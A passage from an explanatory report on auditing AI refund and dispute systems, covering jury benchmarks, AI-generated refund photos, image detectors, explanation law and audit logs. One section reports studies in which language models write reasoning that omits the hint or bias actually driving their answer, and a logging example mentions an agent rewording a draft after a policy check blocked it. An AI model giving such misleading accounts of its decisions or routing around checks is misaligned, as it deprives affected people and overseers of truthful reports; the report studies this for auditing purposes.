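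The table shows results on the 2,005 test cases. Sellers won 62.7% of these, so a program that always answered "seller" would be right that often. The last column averages each method's accuracy on the cases buyers won and its accuracy on the cases sellers won, so the same program would score only 50% there.

| Method | Used images | Accuracy | Average over the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberJurors | Yes | 72.9% | 70.0% |
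| AgentCourt, an earlier court simulator | No | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | No | 63.4% | 68.8% |
| Always "seller" | No | 62.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 48.3% | 49.4% |

Of the 14 single models tested, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Chat were more accurate than always answering "seller", both by less than a point. CyberJurors beat GPT-5.2 Chat by 9.5 points in accuracy but by only 1.2 points in the last column, so much of its advantage seems to come from correcting the lean towards buyers that Sun and colleagues found in the single models. When the human jury split 9 to 8, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 points between cases the buyer won and cases the seller won.

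The lean may partly reflect ordinary consumer norms, which favour buyers more than this platform's rules do. The rules treat signs of use as normal in second-hand goods and require conclusive evidence for a return. Adding them to the basic model's prompt raised its accuracy on the validation cases from 54.2% to 58.8%. Working through the four stages raised accuracy to 67.3%, and using the 17 jurors with their precedents raised it to 72.5%. That last gain took 17 times as much text processing.

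### Why more pictures did not help

The eight models given the images averaged 53.0%, while the six given only the text averaged 55.8%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the image-reading models missed the important details among so many pictures. In one dispute over signs of wear on a hat, Gemini's answer mentioned the yellowing but also cited a made-up claim that the hat was "97% new". The gain from examining evidence selectively also fits this explanation.

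But the comparison doesn't show that images made any model worse, because the two groups contain different models and nobody ran the same model with and without the pictures. Both averages are also well below the score for always answering "seller", so a slightly stronger tendency to favour buyers in one group could explain the gap. Applying the removal test to a particular system's images can settle the question for that system.

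Submitting more evidence didn't win cases for the human disputants either. Buyers submitted an average of 5.5 pieces of evidence and sellers 2.5, yet sellers won most disputes. The researchers also plotted each side's advantage in submissions, length of text and number of images or videos, and saw no relation to who won. They judged this by eye, so they could have missed a weak effect. Still, the finding gives auditors a reason to distrust a system that favours whoever uploads more.

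### Whether the jury is right

All these percentages measure agreement with a jury. The jurors saw the same files as the models and never handled the goods, so all 17 could be wrong about a forged photo, and a system that agreed with them would be marked correct. The jurors also often disagreed with each other. Only 13.9% of the verdicts were unanimous, and 9.1% were 9 to 8, where one changed vote would have reversed the answer counted as correct. The 14 volunteers who supplied the cases had voted with the final verdict 80.3% of the time.

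How much this matters depends on the dispute. If the question is whether a scuff counts as normal wear, there may be no better standard than the opinion of a panel of users, so agreeing with the panel is nearly the same as being correct. But whether a seller's video shows the same vacuum cleaner the buyer received is a question of fact, and the panel's vote can be wrong.

Sun and colleagues note that CyberJurors was right in 87.9% of the cases where its own jurors voted 0 to 17, and they compare this favourably with the volunteers' 80.3%. But they are comparing the system's most confident verdicts with the volunteers' votes on every kind of case.

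### Refund claims with generated images

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who handle refund disputes. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, including one who had worked for both. The interviewees described AI-generated pictures of mould on durians, cracks in shoes and snapped phone cases. Many of these claims were "refund only", meaning the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods, so nobody inspects the item.

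The researchers classify platforms by their main criterion for approving a refund, which is the customer's record on Taobao, JD.com and Dewu, the price on Douyin, and the type of product on Meituan. In practice, staff combine criteria. One platform worker said that refund-only claims of up to 20 RMB (about $3) were "basically directly approved". For more expensive goods, staff check whether the description fits the evidence and consider the customer's history and status. Platforms may automatically approve the first few requests from an ordinary account, but they check frequent claimants more closely. Another worker thought a person should generally handle refund-only claims, but a worker at a different platform described automatic refunds based on two pictures.

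It makes sense to pay a $3 claim without checking it if the check costs more than $3. The calculation changes when a picture takes no effort to make, because the same person can claim again and again. One merchant found that a buyer had used a single manipulated photo to claim from four shops. A platform can look for repeated pictures across all its shops, but a merchant sees only the claims against its own shop.

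Merchants can ask for more angles or a video, but they can't compel the buyer to send them. They can offer an exchange, or a refund on return of the goods, which someone who only wants money will tend to refuse. They can also appeal to the platform, but according to the participants, an appeal needs complete records, such as video of the packing, and has a realistic chance only in high-value cases. One fruit seller can't rely on packing videos, because the fruit may spoil on the way. The seller earned about 1 RMB per order, far less than the labour cost of reporting a customer.

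The burden of proof is in effect on the merchant, who usually has no accepted way to prove that a suspect image was generated. If the platform has already paid and closed the case, recovering the money is hard even when the returned item turns out to be undamaged. Twelve of the 17 merchant-side participants said that proving their case cost them far more than filing the claim cost the buyer.

The interviews show how such claims succeed, but not how common they are. The participants relied on memory, and often nobody had confirmed that an image was generated. The researchers also did not interview any buyers. Merchants grew suspicious when a buyer said the goods were already in the bin, but most people throw mouldy fruit away, so a missing second photo is weak evidence of fraud.

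### Detecting generated and edited photographs

Neither people nor models reliably recognise a generated photo of damage. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, torn clothes and receipts. Six image generators produced a counterpart to each one. In an online test, 136 people without forensic training were right 64.8% of the time. They accepted 34.6% of the generated images as real and rejected 35.8% of the real photos. They rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper.

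Four general-purpose models from late 2025 made the opposite mistake. They accepted all 200 real photos but caught only 44% of the generated images, and 5.9% of those from the most convincing generator. Three specialised detectors did worse, with the best catching 9.2%. The general-purpose models tended to be less accurate when they reported more confidence. Asking several of them adds little because they make the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the generated images, compared with roughly 10% if their errors had been independent.

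People and models made different errors, partly because people considered whether anyone would take such a picture. One participant rejected an image of burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would plate them together, while all four models had accepted it. But people and models were both wrong on 15.2% of the images.

Newer models do somewhat better. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors in October on 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs. The best detector, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photos. Most of these images concerned news and public events, and only 17% showed commerce or everyday life, so the rates may differ for photos of broken lamps.

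Small edits are the hardest to detect. One pair of images in the collection comes from a news report about a photo that someone submitted as proof of having removed a fire hazard, after two parked vehicles had been edited out. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of the 20 such pairs, most detectors accepted both. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that an off-the-shelf detector did better on fully generated images than on partly edited ones. This is a serious weakness when photos support refund claims, because adding a crack to a photo of an intact lamp changes only a small part of the image.

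High scores in a developer's own test can also be misleading. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, collected 186,527 real and generated product photos and trained a detector on about 80% of them. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on the rest. But the real photos were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had largely been recognising the file format.

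They first tried to repair this by converting only the generated images before training. The new detector caught just 24.7% of generated files in their original format, apparently because it had learned to recognise the conversion. Giving real and generated images the same final conversion worked much better, raising the score on original files to 0.892. But the final detector flagged only 142 of 368 local edits, and for a third of the images in a further test, its result depended on the file's compression. An auditor should therefore test a detector on files exactly as the marketplace receives them, and again after ordinary resaving.

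### Where an image came from

An image's provenance is the record of its origin. Phones store details like the camera model and the time in a photo file as Exif metadata, which some of the staff in Zhang and colleagues' study check. But Exif data has no signature, so anyone can change it, and many apps discard it when someone sends a picture.

Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. If the file is changed later, it no longer matches the signature. Google's SynthID instead hides a signal in the pixels of images made by Google's generators. Tan and colleagues point out that many generators use neither and that people can remove the marks. A generator's mark is therefore strong evidence that AI played a part, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the photo is real.

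Platforms can also lose this evidence themselves. The service that hosted Kuturin and colleagues' real photos had converted them all to WebP, and such conversions often discard metadata. Cropping can also remove evidence. In a test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6's detection rate fell from 61.9% on full posts to 34.1% on crops of the pictures in them. Some crops had removed a generator's watermark, and others had removed a caption that conflicted with known events. A marketplace should keep the original upload and run its checks on that.

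Sometimes the marketplace already has an earlier picture of the item. *EditTrack* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a suspicious image was made from a known original with an AI editing tool. For the lamp, the marketplace could test the buyer's photo against the one in the seller's listing. This would expose a buyer who had used AI to add a crack to the listing photo, but not one who had started from a different picture.

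None of these methods ties the photo to the order. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a unique, tamper-evident marker in each package, which the buyer would include in any photo of damage. The marker would address the second question, but it wouldn't show who broke the lamp.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 claims, and 2% of them use fabricated photos. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

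| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 (about 27%) are correct. Honest claims outnumber fabricated ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the honest ones produces most of the flags. If the marketplace refused every flagged claim, it would refuse 490 honest buyers along with the 180 dishonest ones.

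A flag raises the probability of fabrication from 2% to 27%, so it is still useful for deciding which claims to check. But the earlier cost example required a probability of 75% for a refusal. To reach that while catching 90% of the fakes, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of honest claims. With the rates Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 44% of the flags would be right.

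The models that accepted all 200 of Tan and colleagues' real photos may still flag real photos by mistake. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of real photos would have about a 5% chance of accepting all 200. If it also caught 44% of the fakes, only 37% of its flags on these claims would be right. A marketplace needs to test thousands of honest photos before it can rely on a very low false-alarm rate.

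The result also depends on the share of claims that are fabricated. If it were 20% instead of 2%, 82% of the original detector's flags would be correct. A threshold that works for one kind of product may therefore be unfair for another. The true share is hard to find out, and a marketplace that estimated it by counting flags would get 6.7% when the real figure is 2%.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Applying another test with the same error rates to the 670 flagged claims would leave about 162 fabricated claims and 25 honest ones still flagged, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right. Two similar models would not achieve this, because they tend to be wrong about the same pictures. Asking for a photo of the lamp beside its packing slip is a better second check, provided the marketplace doesn't treat a failure to reply as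 proof of fraud.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The same arithmetic applies to a shop that scans faces for known shoplifters, because nearly everyone who walks in is innocent. From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. In December 2023 it settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers from false matches.

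According to the complaint, Rite Aid built a database of tens of thousands of images of people it suspected of wrongdoing. Many were low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, some with people whose alleged offence had taken place thousands of miles away. Acting on these false matches, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. They accused some customers, in front of friends or family, of shoplifting.

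Rite Aid's system misread faces, and even a correct match showed only that the company had once suspected the person. It was weak evidence that they were stealing that day.

The complaint focuses on what Rite Aid failed to check. The company did not test the system's accuracy before using it, ask either of its suppliers whether they had, or keep poor images out of the database. Once the system was running, the company had no procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what employees did about them. It also failed to consider whether errors would affect some customers more than others, and false alarms were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

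The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell others who had received the images to do the same. If it uses any automated biometric security system, it must tell people when it adds them to a database and when it acts against them because of a match. It must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing, and it must stop using any such system whose risks it can't control.

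Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether Rite Aid had broken the law, and the order binds no other company. Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The FTC has also pursued firms that sell recognition and detection software. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector had been 53% accurate in tests on general content.

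Losing a $60 refund is a much smaller harm than being searched in a shop, but under the FTC's policy on unfair practices, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. A marketplace could therefore face much the same complaint if it refused 490 honest claims in every 10,000 and had never measured its detector's false alarms.

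## Whether the stated reason is the one that decided

A marketplace can refuse a claim because its detector flagged the photo and still cite R2 in the notice. R5 requires the notice to name the rule relied on, so an auditor has to find out whether the stated rule had anything to do with the result. People use the word "reason" for three different things here:

- A justification is a reason that would support the decision, whether or not it played any part in it.
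- An explanation is an account of what produced the decision.
- A notice is what the organisation tells the person.

Suppose a buyer sends no photo of the damage, and the system refuses the claim because the buyer's account is a week old. R2 justifies the refusal, but the account's age explains it. A notice that cites only R2 is misleading, although every word in it is true. A notice that cited the account's age would be accurate but would not justify the refusal, because the policy has no rule about new accounts.

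An auditor can check policy consistency from the justification alone. The refusal complies because R2 permits it. The explanation matters for R5 and for the buyer, who may photograph the lamp and be refused again. It also matters for later cases, because a system that refuses new accounts will eventually refuse one with a good photo.

### How a model justifies a decision it reached otherwise

A language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the output format puts the decision first, the model writes "refused" before the reason, then continues with a reason that fits the refusal. The policy is in its prompt and its training data is full of arguments that support their conclusions, so it can usually find a clause to cite.

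Asking for the reasoning before the decision is better than asking for it afterwards, because the decision can then depend on what the model has written. But a fact that the reasoning never mentions can still affect the decision. A model might judge a blurred photo leniently when the customer has a long history and strictly when the account is new, yet write only about the blur in both cases. Some organisations use a separate model call to write the notice from the decision and the policy. That call has no access to how the decision was made, so it can only write a justification.

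People can also give a reason that isn't the one that decided their choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost and gave the quality of the stockings as their reason. None of them mentioned the pair's position.

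### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor can rerun a model on an altered file, which is hard to do with a shopper. Suppose another buyer of the $60 lamp, whose account is a week old, complains in time but sends only a photo of the closed box. The system refuses, and the notice cites R2 because there is no photo of the damage.

The auditor should first confirm that the cited fact is true and that it matters under the rule. Both conditions hold here. The auditor then runs the original file several times, and runs it again with only the cited fact changed, by adding a photo of the broken lamp. Next, the auditor restores the original file and changes a fact that the notice does not cite, such as the age of the account. In the last test, the auditor changes both facts together. The table shows how three imaginary systems might respond. All three refuse the original claim with the same notice.

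| Damage photo | Account | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | New | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Added | New | Refund | Refuse | Refund |
| None | Old | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Added | Old | Refund | Refund | Refund |

System A depends on the photo and not on the account, so its notice is accurate. System B refuses if the photo is missing or the account is new. When both are true, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, so an auditor who stopped there might conclude that neither mattered. B's notice is bad even though the missing photo was enough for a refusal, because a buyer who responds by sending a photo gets refused again.

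System C refuses only when both facts are present. Its notice passes the check on the cited fact, since adding the photo produces a refund. But the system would also have paid an established customer who sent no photo, which breaches R2. Neither fact alone was "the" reason for C's refusal, because the refusal needed both.

The auditor can also test whether the stated rule affected the decision. R2 applies only above $20, so if the auditor lowers the lamp's price to $15, a system that applies R2 should stop asking for a photo. If it still refuses for lack of a photo, it is probably following something other than R2.

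The main limit of this test is the number of possible combinations. Ten facts with two possible values each allow 10 single changes and 45 paired changes, but they make 1,024 different files. An auditor therefore has to guess which uncited facts to try, and the test will miss a backup reason that nobody thinks of. It is also difficult to change only one thing, so this test needs a control, as the removal test does. Here the control is a file with an extra photo of the box. The auditor should compare refusal rates over several runs.

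Even a clean result shows only which facts the decision depended on, not how the model used them to reach it. Knowing which facts mattered is usually enough for a refund decision.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have used the same idea to test whether models' written reasoning reveals what drives their answers. In the best-known early study, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often and wrote reasoning to support it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

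In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether newer models, which reason at length before they answer, state what decided their answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. They kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an account is not evidence that it gives the real reason.

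These hints were artificial. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same failure without hints, for example by asking whether one river is longer than another and then asking the question the other way round. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason first. The 0.04% is far below the 25% above mostly because Chen's figure covers only the cases in which the model had already taken the hint, while Arcuschin's covers all the questions asked.

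Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave several models résumés with realistic details about the employer and instructions to be selective. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Their written reasoning gave no sign of this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such unstated influences. A model proposes facts that might matter, and the software changes each one across many files and reports those that shift decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. Across six models and tasks in hiring, loans and university admissions, it found known influences such as gender and race, and also some that nobody had listed beforehand, such as fluency in Spanish. The hiring audit by Roy and colleagues in November 2026 also found justifications that did not match the decisions.

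However, when METR, a group that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints too complicated to use without working them out in writing, the reasoning almost always revealed the hint. This should help people monitor models for elaborate plans, but I doubt it helps much with refunds, since a model can be harsher on a new account without working anything out in writing.

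The models in the 2025 studies have all been replaced, so a deployer shouldn't assume its own system has the same rates. The deployer can run the test on its own files.

### Refusals of credit

In the United States, people refused credit have a right to specific reasons, which comes close to a right to an explanation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the lender must give the reasons it actually used and may not leave out a principal one. System B's notice would therefore not comply if a lender sent it.

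For a traditional credit score, the commentary also describes how to find the principal reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Income | 33 | 35 | 2 |

In this invented example, the notice should name the card balances and the length of employment. The method works because the score is a sum of separate points for each factor. A language model has no such points, so a lender who uses one has to find the reasons another way, for instance by changing the facts one at a time.

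In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a complex model if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against picking the nearest item from its sample form when the real reason isn't listed. Circulars don't bind lenders, and the bureau can withdraw them easily; in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on either circular. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned discrimination and special lending programmes and would not change this duty.

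### Colorado's disclosure duties

Colorado's 2026 act, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, does not cover ordinary shop refunds. The Colorado General Assembly's text also excludes content moderation and activities related to fraud-prevention technology. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must give the person a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the sources of the personal data. The act doesn't mention reasons, although the law firm Davis Polk points out that the repealed 2024 act required a statement of the principal reasons.

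The attorney general's office put them back in its August draft of the rules. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer must describe the principal reasons for a decision specifically and accurately. If it relied on a score or an inference, it must also disclose that and the data behind it. A deployer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons doesn't comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply the reasons for an individual result.

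A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the rules were still not final at the public hearing on 26 October. The attorney general has to adopt them by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to several parts of the revised draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. One clause presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and the outcome agrees with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically correct, and the same point separates a justification from an explanation. But the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and is the party best placed to have kept such evidence.

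It is less clear how soon anyone will enforce the act. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general intends to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The AI company xAI also sued to challenge the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. However, the suit began as a challenge to a law that no longer exists, and on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

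California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they let a person learn how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This is closer to an explanation than anything in Colorado's act, but the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds and only where the system replaces human decision-making.

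### The right to an explanation in the EU

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

The Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far changes in their data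 would have altered the result, which is what the test above measures.

Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. In Colorado, the deployer may withhold a trade secret and need only tell the person it has done so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers most of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not shop refunds. It can apply even if a person made the final decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems. The articles listed for delay include the one that defines high-risk systems but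 not Article 86, so the date from which people can rely on the right is disputable.

### Whether a notice lets someone contest the decision

An accurate notice can show people what to object to. In one of the sample notices in Colorado's August draft, an insurer tells a homeowner that it denied a claim because of earlier claims and likely future claims inferred from location. Neither reason has much to do with whether the house was damaged. The homeowner could object to both, but wouldn't have known about them if the notice had cited a policy exclusion instead.

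Other parts of the draft are less helpful. "Health condition information" counts as a specific reason, though a person given that reason can't tell which record to check. If the system rejected a job application as incomplete, the notice must list what was missing. But the employer doesn't have to accept the missing documents unless the applicant requests a human review, which may not be available if it isn't commercially reasonable. The right to correct data doesn't cover predictions or scores, so a borrower can correct a wrong address but not the inference that people at the right address don't repay.

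*Making review rights usable*, a comment Contestability filed on the rules in October, argues that a right to review is useless to people unless they can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. The privacy group EPIC told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties, so a person who gets a vague notice can complain but can't sue over it under the act.

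Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected more broadly in 2017 that people harmed by an automated decision mostly want it put right, and that an explanation is probably not the remedy they need. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest errors. If the notice cites a missing photo and the buyer did send one, the buyer can quickly prove the mistake. A misread rule is harder to prove, but a buyer who knows which rule the system applied can at least look it up.

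Notices are least useful when they omit the real reason. The buyer whom System B refused could learn that the account's age mattered only by making the same claim from an older account. The marketplace could run that comparison on a thousand past claims without involving any buyers. None of the notice duties described here expressly requires such a test, but a lender or a Colorado employer that has to state its reasons accurately will find it difficult to do so without something similar.

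## Records that make a later audit possible

To rerun a past claim with one fact changed, the marketplace needs the original file, the prompt, and the versions of the model and policy it used. A rerun can't replace a record of the first run, because the model may answer differently. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, notes that providers also update hosted models without announcing it. If a model describes the padding in the lamp's packing photo as adequate today, an auditor still doesn't know how it described the padding on the day of the charge, so the marketplace has to store the output when the model produces it.

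### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the finding an auditor would have to defend, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the verdict on compliance with a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element needs its own evidence, which gives five conditions:

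| Condition | Main measures | The lamp's file |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each | Has the refund and the charge, but not the step that chose the payer |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases in the record; how much the missing phases contained | Nothing between the photos and the notice |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules the record can settle; delay before a violation can be found | Settles R1, R2 and R4, but not R3, and R5 only in part |
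| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete responsibility chain; average length of chain recovered | Chain stops at "the system" |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record | Ordinary files, level 0 |

A single measure of a log's completeness can be misleading. If a log records "payment made" for every refund but gives no amounts or payees, it covers every action, but an auditor can't reconstruct any of them. A log that omits one phase in ten may be missing one step or a thousand, depending on how many steps those phases contained.

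Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent queries customer records and emails the result, but the log omits that a policy check blocked the first draft and a person approved a reworded one. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the check. The same problem would arise if a refund system tried a second payer after a check rejected the first, and the log omitted the rejection.

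The integrity levels are no protection (0), a log that only accepts additions (1), a hash chain (2) and digital signatures that outsiders can verify (3). A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so an edit to an old entry breaks every later link. Signing an existing log protects it only from the time of signing.

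An execution counts as auditable if every measure of whether the evidence exists reaches a threshold that the deployer sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set these thresholds. The share of rules that an auditor can check from the record also gives every rule equal weight, so a marketplace could score 0.8 because four of its five rules can be checked, even if the fifth is R3, the only one that decides whether a seller loses money.

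### What one missing field does

According to Nian and colleagues, a record can't be used to determine whether a rule was followed if the rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could supply it. This holds however many other events the record contains.

The verdict that the lamp's refund met R2 took for granted that the stored photo was the one the buyer sent with the claim. Suppose instead that the marketplace deletes photos after 90 days and never stored their hashes. A year later an auditor checks the refund, and the buyer sends in a photo of a cracked lamp. Two histories fit the log equally well:

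- The buyer sent this photo with the claim, and the refund complied with R2.
- The buyer sent no photo with the claim and took this one later, so the refund violated R2.

The log is identical in both histories, so any method that relies on it must return the same verdict for both. That verdict can only be "undecidable", because "complied" would be wrong in the second history and "violated" would be wrong in the first. The same is true of every claim over $20 in that log. More entries of the same kind would not help, because they would lack the same field.

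If the record included the file's hash, the auditor could compare it with the hash of the new copy. A match would show that the buyer had sent this exact file, and a person could then check it for the damage. However, a copy that has passed through a messaging app may no longer match.

The formal proof is shorter because it builds the result into its definition of a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all in the record. Taken literally, this definition makes R2 undecidable even for a $15 mug, although the price alone shows that no photo was needed. The required fields should therefore depend on the case. The proposition still holds for expensive items, so someone has to compare the log's fields with the policy before the first claim arrives.

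### Whether adequate records are rare, and whether they are practical

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three of their group's own tools. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. They argue that such a system can't produce trustworthy records either. This is plausible, but a project can have a security hole and still keep excellent logs. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. The 617 findings are therefore weak and indirect evidence about how many systems keep adequate records.

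There is better evidence that keeping good records need not slow a system down much. Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools, checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 calls it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so speed is a poor reason not to log payments. Aegis also stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it reliably recorded only the component that made the call, not whoever was upstream of it. For the lamp, it would have recorded the charge and the software that made it, but probably not who had set up that software to charge sellers.

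The last tool is meant for cases where logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution was only 21.5–24.5%, though other methods reached at most 4.2%. The tool is a poor substitute for a log, since someone has to install the signal beforehand and it can't show whether a payment complied with a rule.

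Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown all five conditions at work in a complete audit of one real system. They examined only open-source projects, so companies' private systems may be better or worse.

### From one decision to a claim about all of them

Organisations seldom make public statements about a single decision. They claim that a person approves every large payment, or that they charge sellers only for bad packing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt a method that accountants use for such statements. They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict. The marketplace's claim about sellers might become:

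- **Policy and version:** R3, in the version in force in March.
- **Scope:** every charge to a seller from 1 to 31 March.
- **Records and their writers:** the decision log, written by the refund system; the list of charges, written by the payment company; and the packing photos, uploaded by buyers and sellers. The auditor must be able to obtain all of them.
- **Decision rule:** what would support the claim and what would contradict it.

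Under the usual rule, one proven violation contradicts the claim, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every charge and that each charge complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If the lamp was among the March charges, the auditor can't support the claim, because nobody can show that the packing was bad, but that charge alone doesn't contradict the claim either.

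Zhao and colleagues add three conditions that an agent's own logs tend to fail.

To check that a decision log is complete, an auditor needs a record that the system does not write. Suppose a marketplace's log lists 412 charges, all of them justified. The log would look the same if the marketplace had made an unjustified 413th charge and left it out. The log alone therefore can't establish that every charge was justified, but the payment company's list would expose the extra charge.

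Refusals are harder to cover because no money moves. To support a claim about refusals, the marketplace would need another outside record, such as the log of a separate mail service that delivers its notices. Without one, refusals are the easiest decisions to leave out, and they are also the ones buyers are most likely to dispute.

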